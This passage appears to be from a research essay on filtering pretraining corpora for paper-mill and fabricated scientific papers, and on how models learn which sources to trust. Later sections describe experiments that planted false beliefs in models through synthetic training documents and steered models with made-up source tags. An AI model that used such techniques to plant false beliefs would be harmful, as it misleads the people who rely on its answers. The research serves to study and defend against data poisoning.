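Publishers' screening should speed up the decline of tortured phrases in new papers. The screener's FAQ lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, IEEE and several others as users, and some of them check manuscripts before publication. Paper mills can also consult the public list of phrases and rewrite any that appear in their manuscripts.

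Detectors for machine-written prose are a poor replacement for signs like tortured phrases. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) tested seven detectors on English essays by second-language test-takers, and they classified more than half as machine-written. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. They were also easy to evade. When Liang asked ChatGPT to revise its own scientific abstracts in more technical language, the best detection rate fell from 68% to 28%. A builder who filtered papers this way would lose honest work by second-language writers and keep much of the fabricated text. Even a correct detection would be weak evidence that a paper's content is false, since many authors use a model only to polish their English.

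Invented references are a newer sign of fabrication. An audit of nearly 2.5 million papers, described in infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026), found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, a twelvefold rise in two years. This rate is about 14 times that of tortured phrases in 2021, though the two figures come from different databases. An invented reference is weaker evidence of fraud than a tortured phrase, because an honest researcher may have let a model compile the bibliography and not checked it. Paper mills can also fix invented references easily.

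### Screening a training corpus

No published study appears to have counted tortured phrases in a pretraining corpus. The closest, *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, turned the screener's list into text patterns that run directly on files, without a database subscription. It tested the patterns on articles that Hindawi published from 2020 to 2022. The patterns flagged 2,455 articles, 1,948 of which the screener had also flagged. Together, the two methods flagged 3,371 articles in 139 journals.

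The two methods often disagreed. Of the first 200 results the team checked, both methods correctly matched 100. Another 48 were false alarms, which the team traced to problems with the database and its queries. The other 52 were cases that the patterns missed, partly because the patterns skip figures, tables and references.

At its overall rate, the screener would flag about 5,700 of the 40 million papers in peS2o, the collection used in Dolma. The true number could be several times higher or lower, because peS2o holds open-access papers, and Hindawi, which paper mills targeted heavily, published only open-access papers. Matching 7,000 phrases against that much text takes little computation compared with the filters that builders already run. Most of the effort would go into reading the flagged papers, which would take about 950 hours at ten minutes each.

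A builder can skip most of that work, because leaving a paper out of a corpus is not an accusation. Dropping all 5,700 without reading them would remove 0.014% of the collection. For ordinary web pages, requiring at least two different phrases would be safer, since there will be many innocent matches among billions of pages. Spinbot is marketed as a general article rewriter, so web pages probably contain spun text as well.

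Removing the papers flagged for tortured phrases would hardly change the share of fabricated papers. The phrases are more useful for testing venue labels, because a cluster of them in one journal suggests that its editorial checks have failed, which also affects its papers without such phrases. A search for 30 phrases pointed to *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, and acceptance dates then identified most of the 500 questionable articles. A corpus builder could have dropped the volumes from early 2021 and kept the earlier ones, which a rule covering the whole journal would not have allowed.

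## Quality classifiers and the credentials they learn from

A tortured phrase is strong evidence against a paper, but few papers contain one. Quality classifiers give weaker evidence about every document in a crawl, whatever its venue, and builders already run them over most of their web text. If a classifier could tell good papers from bad ones, builders wouldn't need venue labels. Whether a classifier can do this depends largely on the examples of good text it learns from, and many of those examples have credentials of their own.

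### From examples to a score

Filtering with a classifier usually takes five steps:

1. The builder chooses a positive set, a collection of documents that stand for good text, and draws a sample of ordinary web pages for contrast.
2. A program turns each document into numbers. The fastText tool does this quickly by averaging learned values for the document's words and pairs of neighbouring words. A small neural network that summarises the text is slower.
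3. A small model learns to tell the two collections apart.
4. That model gives every document in the crawl a score $s$ between 0 (like ordinary web text) and 1 (like the positive set).
5. The builder keeps the top-scoring documents, or keeps documents at random with better odds for higher scores.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that a perfect classifier would assign. Let $p_+(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ under the kind of writing in the positive set, and $p_-(x)$ its probability under ordinary web text. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of each,

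$$s(x) = \frac{p_+(x)}{p_+(x) + p_-(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{s(x)}{1 - s(x)} = \log\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}.$$

Ranking documents by classifier score is therefore the same as ranking them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares the positive set with the web, whereas the ratio for a venue label compared fabricated papers with sound ones. The classifier can separate sound papers from fabricated ones only if the wording of the two differs.

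OpenAI chose text for GPT-3 with a random rule, and Gao and colleagues copied it for the web pages in The Pile. For each document, a program draws a number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. It keeps the document if the number is greater than $1 - s$. This works out to

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter:

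| Score | Chance of keeping, $\alpha = 3$ | Chance of keeping, $\alpha = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 75.1% | 42.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Overall share kept, as measured for The Pile | 23.9% | 6.0% |

The filter for GPT-3's training data sampled documents at random, favoring those the classifier scored highly, and set the Pareto parameter that controls its strictness to 9. Gao and colleagues set it to 3 because that left them with the amount of text they needed. At 3, a good document that the classifier scores at zero still has a one in eight chance of being kept. A filter that kept only the top-scoring tenth of documents would always discard it.

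### Who picked the good examples

The quality classifier for The Pile's web pages used OpenWebText2 as its positive set. OpenWebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a combined score of at least 3, so a page scored well if its text resembled pages that Reddit users had voted for. Gao and colleagues also tried using the whole Pile, including its journal papers, as the positive set, but dropped that version because its sensitivity was low.

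Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared several positive sets directly. For each one they trained the same kind of classifier, kept the top 10% of pages, and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the result. The general score below averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

| Positive set | General score | MMLU exams |
|---|---|---|
| Chat instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
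| Wikipedia, popular Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Popular Reddit links | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The explanations in the best set come from a Reddit forum, "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple answers, and were also selected by votes. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the set as mostly instructions and questions with answers, in contrast to encyclopedic or book-style prose. Wikipedia, the source with the best reputation for accuracy, was not the best positive set. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for identifying good training text.

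Other builders train classifiers on a language model's grades instead of a positive set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 on educational quality. A small classifier trained on those grades then scored 15 trillion tokens of web text, and the builders kept 1.3 trillion. According to *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), which applies the same method to Chinese text, the scale focuses mainly on grade-school and middle-school material. A specialised research paper could therefore get a low grade because it is difficult.

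*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) adapts the scale for medical students and doctors. A page earns a point for each of five things: some medical information, little noise, specialised and dense content, a coherent structure, and expert synthesis or practical guidance. A page reporting an invented clinical trial could earn all five points if it were clearly written and recommended a treatment.

Even after grading, a document's source can affect whether it is selected. In the recipe of *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, web pages need a grade above 2.75 to enter the first stage of training, but PDFs need only 1.75. The lower threshold for PDFs may partly correct for a grading scale that suits web pages better.

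*Nemotron-CC* (2024), which documents a web corpus from NVIDIA, compares the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers on a single web crawl and finds that they select mostly different pages. Together they rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but only 10.1% of these were in both selections. Models trained on either selection still did about equally well, with average accuracies of 59.0% and 58.4% on ten tests.

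### What the filtering improves

The best evidence for classifiers is the controlled comparison by Li and colleagues. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, ordinary rule-based cleaning of web text gave a general score of 27.5, and adding their classifier raised it to 30.2. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 63.7% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. OLMo-1.7, an open model of the same size from the Allen Institute, reached 54.0% after 2.1 trillion, though the two models also differed in other ways.

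The same experiments include a filter that resembles a venue label. PageRank measures a web page's prominence from the links that point to it, much as an impact factor measures a journal's from its citations. Keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank gave a score of 26.1, worse than not filtering by PageRank and worse than filtering pages by their text. Li and colleagues couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs, however. Nobody has run the equivalent test with journals, and links to web pages may be a weaker sign of quality than citations.

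They also tested adding trusted sources to web text, with a third of the tokens in one mixture coming from Wikipedia, books, arXiv, Stack Exchange and GitHub. This raised the general score by 2.2 points when the web text came from the lightly filtered C4 corpus, but lowered it by 1.6 points when they used their own filtered text. Trusted sources may help mainly by making up for bad web pages.

That seems to conflict with the Allen Institute's decision to increase the share of academic PDFs in Dolma 3. But the Allen Institute's tests leaned towards science, mathematics and code, while Li and colleagues concentrated on language understanding and say their models are weaker at mathematics and code. They also added all five sources together, so the result doesn't show the effect of arXiv alone.

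Nait Saada and colleagues investigated why filtering helps. They filtered web text with five different positive sets and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, generally rose as the filter got stricter. (With a mathematical positive set, it fell again at the strictest setting.)

If the filter helped by collecting text like the positive set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. For every set except ARC-Easy, they improved under mild filtering and then got worse as the filters became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest filters left the models worse at predicting the set than a model trained on unfiltered text.

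A document's score depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the document is in the positive set relative to the web, so a strict filter favours the part of the positive set that least resembles the web. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one positive set into ten groups by score and found that stricter filtering steadily improved prediction only for the high-scoring groups, which were also closer to the test questions. If the positive set were journal articles, a strict filter would presumably favour the most specialised and formulaic ones.

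They also report that a model trained on filtered text beat one trained directly on a large "high-quality" set, 53.8% to 50.1%. The large set was the top 20% of a web crawl according to one classifier, and the filtered text was the top 1% according to a second classifier, which used the large set as positive examples. Since classifiers selected both sets, the result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helps, but not that filtered web pages beat text that people chose by hand.

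A further experiment tested whether the scores measure quality in a stronger sense. When some documents in a corpus had their words shuffled, models trained on cleaner mixtures often predicted dirtier mixtures better than models trained on those dirtier mixtures did. Sorting text by classifier score did not produce this pattern. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly measure similarity of style or subject, and that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. The scores are therefore better suited to cleaning up a web crawl than to ranking journal articles, few of which are bad in this sense.

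### The mill paper that looks right

A classifier trained with articles from Scopus journals as positive examples and random web pages as negative examples learns the features that separate journal articles from web pages, such as section headings, citations, technical terms and cautious phrasing. Paper mills copy all of these features to get past editors. Removing every mill paper from the positive set would change the classifier little, since the sound papers have the same features.

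The effect is likely to be small, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a typical sound paper is 1,000 times as probable among journal articles as on the web, and a paper-mill paper only 500 times as probable. The classifier scores them 0.999 and 0.998. With $\alpha = 3$, the filter keeps 99.7% of papers like the sound one and 99.4% of papers like the mill one. A clear blog post that is 50 times as probable on the web as in a journal scores 0.02, and the filter keeps it 13% of the time.

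Such a classifier's score also wouldn't be independent of a database listing. The classifier learned from listed journals, so multiplying its likelihood ratio by the listing's would count some of the same evidence twice.

A venue label covers a whole journal, whereas a classifier scores each page, so it can discard a garbled or nonsensical article from a famous journal and keep a good explanation that has no venue. In the crawl that *Nemotron-CC* analyses, the FineWeb-Edu classifier selected 39,228 pages from wordpress.com, which hosts blogs, and the DataComp-LM classifier selected 85,378. For both classifiers, wordpress.com was the most common domain among the selected pages. A rule that required an ISSN or an academic address would have dropped nearly all of these pages. The counts don't show how many of the posts are good, however, and both classifiers also often selected pages from the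 student-essay sites 123helpme.com and antiessays.com.

Builders could use known bad papers instead of web pages as the contrast text, so that the classifier would have to learn what separates bad papers from good ones. Bless and colleagues did this with retracted papers, and their classifier was much better at recognising papers from paper mills than papers with falsified data. This approach helps only to the extent that bad papers are worded differently from good ones.

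### Four documents

The argument is easier to judge on particular cases. Suppose a paper full of tortured phrases and a fluent fabricated one both appear in Scopus journals. A sound paper in awkward English appears in a small unlisted journal, and a good explanatory blog post has no venue. These four are deliberately hard for a label, since most papers in listed journals are sound. The outcomes below are predictions from how each method works:

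| Document | Database listing | Classifier trained on journal articles | Classifier trained on plain explanations | Language model that grades the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with tortured phrases | Keeps | Probably keeps | Probably drops | Could go either way |
| Fluent fabricated paper | Keeps | Keeps | Probably drops | Probably keeps |
| Sound paper in awkward English | Drops | Probably keeps | Probably drops | Could go either way |
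| Good blog post | Drops | Probably drops | Keeps | Keeps, if the scale rewards teaching |

A fastText classifier can miss tortured phrases because it averages over the whole document. In a 5,000-word paper with 25 tortured phrases of two words each, the phrases affect 50 single words and about 75 word pairs, or roughly 125 of 10,000 features. The rest look like those of any other paper in the field. A search for listed phrases does better because two matches are enough to flag a paper.

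Awkward English has a similar effect on the average, so a classifier strict enough to drop the paper with tortured phrases for its wording would probably also drop a sound paper in awkward English. Checking the papers against a list of tortured phrases can separate them.

The classifier trained on explanations drops both bad papers, but only because they are papers, so it would probably drop most sound papers too. This is fine for a builder who filters web pages with the classifier and admits papers separately, as the Allen Institute did for Dolma 3, but then the classifier does not affect which papers get in.

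None of these methods removes a fluent fabricated paper without also removing similar papers that are sound. A stronger language model that checks the full text for errors might catch some fabrications, such as impossible statistics, but not carefully invented data.

### Language models as graders of papers

*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* describes how ByteDance used a language model to grade arXiv papers, but the pool of 356,000 papers was for instruction tuning, a later stage of training. Before the model scored the papers, the team applied strict rules on length, language, number of sections and repeated paragraphs, so the report doesn't show how many papers the model's scores removed. The team kept 220,000 papers after balancing the subjects. Its experiments compared two ways of presenting the same papers to a model, so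 they don't show whether choosing papers by score helped.

A model can also learn to predict the venue label. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, fine-tuned models to predict which of four prestige tiers a paper's journal belonged to. The models were given only a short description of the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal name. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across eight fields, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Two frontier models without this training averaged 34.3% and 30.9%. In management, a panel of 48 editors and board members reached 41.6% by majority vote.

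A model can identify a psychology journal's tier 85.5% of the time without access to a paper's results. This is good evidence that journals select papers consistently, even though individual reviewers agree only a little more often than chance. But the model's predictions can't be based on whether the results are true. It has learned which questions and framings prestigious journals publish, and a fabricated study can share them.

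Some of the accuracy may also come from learning which subjects each journal covers. Gong and colleagues argue against this because models without the training stayed close to chance, but a model may need examples to learn how subjects and tiers go together. When picking the higher-tier paper from a pair, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's tier as a stand-in for quality and don't claim that it measures quality itself. Using their models to score papers from unlisted journals would extend the prestige ranking to papers that no prestigious journal had assessed.

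The most direct evidence on bad papers comes from tests in which general-purpose models graded them. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted or raised other serious concerns. They had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess each title and abstract 30 times using the quality guidelines from Britain's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 190 of the articles relatively high scores, rating them world-leading, internationally excellent or close to it.

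The test has no comparison group of sound articles with similar publicity, so it doesn't show whether the retracted ones scored lower. Journals had also corrected or replaced some of the articles, and may have retracted others after the model's training data ended in October 2023. Even so, a builder who selected papers by these grades would have kept most of the 217.

Asking a model directly whether a paper has been retracted works only slightly better. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly answered no for between 82% and 88% of them. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 other articles when the input was the title and abstract. A "yes" is therefore strong evidence, but a list of retractions gives a builder the same information more completely.

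Graders also respond to a paper's subject and wording. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), Thelwall had two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 life-science journals, all published by MDPI. Of the articles that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked in the top half, 55.5% used "we" in the title or abstract, compared with 39.1% in the bottom half. "Gene", "cells", "expression" and "novel" were more common in the top half, and "questionnaire", "patients" and "cross-sectional" in the bottom half. The two models favoured different subjects, so at least one must be biased, though Thelwall can't tell how much of the pattern reflects real differences in quality.

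These preferences are a problem for a corpus builder because paper mills also concentrate on laboratory studies of genes and cells. A builder who kept the best-scoring articles across the life sciences could end up with more fabricated papers than one who chose at random.

Credentials can affect the grade as well. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which ChatGPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they appeared to come from less prestigious institutions. Chen and colleagues told their retraction detector to consider whether a paper appeared in a top journal. A builder who wants a judgment of the text alone should remove the names of authors, institutions and journals before grading.

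These tests asked for an overall grade, mostly from a title and abstract. Litvak gave models whole papers and asked them to find errors, and the best model found most of the ones he had planted. Some of the difference in results comes from newer models, but a model also can't check tables it hasn't seen. Asking for specific errors in the full text is probably the better use of a language model, though it costs far more than running a small classifier.

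### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have scored known paper-mill or retracted papers with the classifiers that builders use for pretraining text. It would be cheap, because the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers are public and the papers are already on lists. It could go like this:

1. Take the 3,605 retracted mill papers that Bless and colleagues collected, and match each with an unretracted paper from the same journal, year and topic. Matching within journals holds the venue label constant.
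2. Add the 2,213 articles that Richardson and colleagues linked through shared images, matched in the same way. Most of them are still unretracted, so they probably include more convincing fakes.
3. Remove retraction notices, "retracted" watermarks, and the names of journals, authors and institutions. Otherwise a classifier could score a paper on what happened to it after publication.
4. Score everything with both public classifiers, a classifier trained on articles from listed journals, and a language model that looks for errors in the full text.
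5. For each method and threshold, divide the share of mill papers that pass by the share of matched papers that pass.
6. Repeat the scoring with the names put back, to measure how much the credentials matter.

Comparing the scores of early preprints with those of their copy-edited journal versions would also test how a classifier scores awkward English. Many papers exist in both forms, and if the science is the same in both, any difference in score comes from the presentation.

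With 3,605 papers per group, the sample is large enough to give a clear answer. If about half the papers in each group pass, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points. If a classifier's ratio within a journal were 0.9, the classifier would be about as informative as dropping journals that a database has removed, and a builder could gain a little from using both. If the ratio were 1, the classifier would add no information about fabrication beyond the journal's name. A ratio above 1 is also possible, since paper mills write to a template and classifiers may score such text highly.

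## How models learn which sources to believe

Filtering by classifier or venue label determines which papers enter a corpus, but not how much a model learns from each one. If training leads a model to absorb claims from some sources more fully than from others, a journal's reputation could affect the model's answers even if whoever built the corpus never looked at the journal.

### What it means to internalize a statement

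In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) say that a model internalizes a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has only memorized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can finish the sentence, while a model that has internalized it will send a tourist who wants to see the tower to Rome.

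Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this more strictly in *Believe It or Not*. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting one false claim, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used the claim in loosely related tasks (such as writing code for a smart oven), whether it kept to the claim when another model argued against it, and whether its internal activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. Conceivable falsehoods did well on all three tests. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were much more fragile. Below, "belief" is shorthand for this pattern of behaviour.

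Pretraining only rewards predicting the next token, but a model can still internalize one statement more than another because documents overlap. Each training step changes the parameters to predict one batch of text better. A change that also helps predict other batches tends to last, while later steps undo a change that makes them harder to predict. A model might also learn more generally that text with a certain mark usually helps predict other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with Wikipedia, whose articles are probably more useful for predicting other documents than posts on 4chan.

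### An experiment with two meaningless marks

To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings of characters as marks, since these had no prior reputation. They took Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model pretrained on The Pile, and trained it further on short texts about 4,000 famous people. They gave each person a random alias. Some texts were definitions containing a mark, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as what xyz did (queen).

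The training had two stages:

1. In stage one, 1,000 people had definitions with the reliable mark, and the answers about them fitted the person named. Another 1,000 had definitions with the unreliable mark, and the answers never fitted. An alias defined as Socrates might turn out to have lived in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them.
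2. In stage two, the model saw definitions of new aliases for new people, with no questions. Some definitions had the reliable mark and others the unreliable one.

The team then asked questions about the new aliases and counted a definition as correct regardless of its mark. Nothing in the stage-two text showed which definitions to use, so any difference between the marks had to come from how each was used in stage one.

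The model answered questions about aliases better when the aliases had the reliable mark. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the gap over 20 runs instead of giving a single figure, and they describe it as "small but significant". The gap was substantially larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the marks affected only how much it used the definitions afterwards.

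The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Larger models may not be better at judging sources, though, because the test relies on facts that a small model may not have learned, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The same effect appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models. The results were less conclusive for T5, which has a different architecture and showed no clear effect on one of the two datasets.

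Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some stage-two definitions a third mark that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable mark. If it had learned to trust the reliable mark more, it should have done better on the definitions with that mark. The researchers say they can't explain this result, although the model did do better with the reliable mark when they combined the two stages into one.

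Gradient alignment is a partial explanation for the main effect. A gradient is the direction in which a piece of text pushes the model's parameters during training. After stage one, the gradients of definitions with the reliable mark were more closely aligned with the gradients of the matching answers, so learning a definition also helped the model answer the questions. Small batches of training text are thought to encourage this kind of alignment. The effect did fade as the batches grew, but accuracy on everything else fell too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same result as the model inferring how reliable each source is from the facts it has seen.

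The mark seems to matter more when the model learns a statement than when it recalls one. With the standard word order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not detect which mark the alias had carried from the model's activations while it answered a question. If journals work the same way, a model could give a journal's claims extra weight without being able to report which journal they came from.

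### How reliable the mark has to be

In the main experiment, the marks perfectly separated true definitions from false ones. The team then varied the marks' accuracy, $\alpha$, which was both the share of definitions with the reliable mark that were true and the share of definitions with the unreliable mark that were false. The main experiment corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the marks carry no information.

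The gap between the marks shrank as $\alpha$ fell. At 0.5 the marks had no effect, and the model internalized definitions only according to whether they fitted the questions. At 0.95 a mark's record of reliability outweighed the evidence about a particular alias. The model internalized false definitions with the reliable mark more than true definitions with the unreliable mark, although it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

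The same numbers can be written as a likelihood ratio. Both marks appear equally often, so

$$\frac{P(\text{reliable mark} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{reliable mark} \mid \text{true})} = \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha},$$

which is 0.05 at $\alpha = 0.95$ and 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The rough estimate for cancer papers in the top tenth of journals was 0.73, which corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.58$. So the difference between top journals and other journals, as far as fabrication goes, is probably too slight to teach a model much. The comparison is loose, because half the definitions in the experiment were false and far fewer papers are.

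The difference between journal articles and the open web should be much larger. A model could reasonably learn to absorb claims more readily from text that looks like a journal article, and it would then give a fabricated trial in a good journal more credence because of the sound papers around it. On this reasoning, the few fabricated papers in a mostly sound journal get the most undeserved credence. In a journal that paper mills have overrun, fabricated papers gain little credence, but the remaining sound papers get less than they deserve.

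"Reliable" in this experiment also means consistent with the rest of the training text, and consistent text can be false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source look good. On a narrow topic, paper-mill articles written from the same template may mostly agree with one another.

### From random marks to real journals

The argument about venue labels takes several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

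| Step | Evidence | Tested on real journals? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers contain clues to their venue | Gong and colleagues' models predicted a journal's tier from a short description of the study | Yes, after special training |
| Models pick up sources' reputations | Models' ratings of news outlets match professional ratings to some extent | Not in these tests |
| Models internalize new claims more fully from sources with a good record | Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this with random marks; Slocum and colleagues found no effect from credible names | Not in these tests |
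| False claims gain from a source's good record | Krasheninnikov and colleagues' test at $\alpha = 0.95$ | Not in this test |

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and found that their credibility ratings for eight news outlets correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service that is itself contested. This suggests that models can pick up a real source's reputation, but it doesn't show that they learn the source's claims more firmly. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses a benchmark based on real news outlets, which highlights a limit of any single rating. A source can be credible on one kind of claim and not on another. A single rating for a journal that publishes across dozens of fields has the same limit.

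Slocum and colleagues provide the best evidence against the idea that models learn which sources to believe. They rewrote their synthetic documents to feature famous, credible people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or none at all. None of these changes affected how strongly the model believed the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some of the tests, but this also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

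I don't think this rules out an effect for journals. All 40,000 documents supported the same claim, and 10,000 were already enough to make the model believe the more plausible claims, so a credible name could add little. A fabricated paper on a rare disease, by contrast, may be one of only a few documents on its subject. The names also had no track record within the training text, whereas Krasheninnikov's marks did. But the experiment's documents are much closer to ordinary text than aliases and random strings are, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their toy datasets as a limitation.

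### Web addresses as source tags

Ordinary pretraining discards most information about where a document came from. A builder can restore it with a source tag, which is text attached to a document that names its source or rates its reliability. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain at the top of each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. They left the tags out for the last 10% of training, a "cooldown", because a model that always saw tags did much worse on untagged questions.

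A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of tagged text averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so tagging reduced the data needed by a third. Each setting was run only once, but tagging also helped models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and worked with three different corpora.

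The average was still 56.7% when the team replaced each domain with a random string, so the tags didn't have to mean anything. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", worked less well. A tag seems to help mainly by marking which documents come from the same source. If so, an ISSN might make a good tag for journal articles, since it is also an arbitrary code for a source, while a tag such as "edu" would be too coarse.

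Tags can also steer a trained model. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no web address before the question, 53.6% with 4chan's address and 60.9% with a trivia site's. Gao, Wettig and colleagues got a similar gain from factquizmaster.com, an address they made up. This is a little worrying for venue labels, because an imitation of a university's or journal's address might bring the same benefit as the real one.

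Other teams have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational quality. Models tagged with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but the advantage appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. They also couldn't reproduce the gain from the cooldown method, although they used a different corpus and different test software.

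Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried quality ratings as tags, which are closer to what a venue label is meant to be. The ratings, whole numbers from 3 to 5, didn't help, and combining them with web addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used the same ratings at ten times the resolution, and these sped up training about as much as addresses did. The average scores were 47.3% with fine ratings, 47.7% with addresses, 46.6% with coarse ratings and 46.7% with no tags. A "peer-reviewed" tag has only two values, so it would probably do no better than the coarse ratings.

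There are at least two objections to reading these results as evidence about trust. First, the end of a web address often summarises the page, so it reveals some of the text the model has to predict. Second, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that tags can make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage, presumably because the tag usually identifies it.

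More importantly, these experiments measured accuracy on general tests, not whether the models stopped relying on claims from bad sources. The closest test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Gao, Wettig and colleagues' tagged model scored 38.5% on it, and the ordinary model scored 35.2%. That gain is about the margin of error for one score, and an ordinary model with more data reached 37.8%.

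### Documents marked as false

A builder who knows that a paper is fabricated or retracted could keep it in the pretraining text and label it as such, so that the model learns both what the paper claimed and that the claim is wrong, but recent experiments suggest that the model mostly learns the claim.

Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice stating that somebody had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. These notices weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Yet when the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily found the notice and recognised that they were false. Fabricated papers are written to be plausible, so they belong to the group for which the notices failed.

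Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got similar results with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, using strongly worded notices at both the beginning and the end of each document. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claim as false:

| Training documents | Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres | An invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
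| No notice | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Notices that the text is false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No notice, corrected gradients | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

On average, the notices did not help. The novelists are probably the closest match to an obscure fabricated finding, because the model had no earlier knowledge to weigh against the claim. Training on a paragraph and five paraphrases, repeated over 20 steps, made it accept almost everything.

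The last row shows Penman's own method, which leaves the text unchanged and changes how the model learns from it. A small additional network adjusts the gradients during training. Penman trained this network by comparing the model's answers with those of a copy that was told in its prompt that the claims were fictional. The trained network worked on documents it had never seen, and the model's general abilities didn't suffer. A version of the network also taught the model to attribute the false claims to a named source, but the model did so mostly when asked whether the claims were real.

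This is promising for retracted papers, but Penman tested it only on fine-tuning, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a small set of adjustable weights. Each new kind of notice requires about 190 hours on a high-end processor, and the effect disappears if the later training uses a lower learning rate than the network was trained for. It is unknown whether the method would work in pretraining.

Krasheninnikov's random marks may have worked where plain English notices did not because the questions in stage one repeatedly showed that definitions with the unreliable mark led to wrong answers. The notices had only their meaning, and nothing in the training text penalised a model for ignoring it. Penman suggests another possible reason, that notices are short compared with the documents they describe. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, the mark was a large part of a very short text.

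Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small test in which they skipped stage one and used the words "is" and "is not" as the marks. The model showed better learning of the "is" statements than the "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about things like the person's country. So even a plain denial had only part of its intended effect. A retraction notice that repeats a false claim to deny it may have the same problem, and a correction that states the true result is probably safer.

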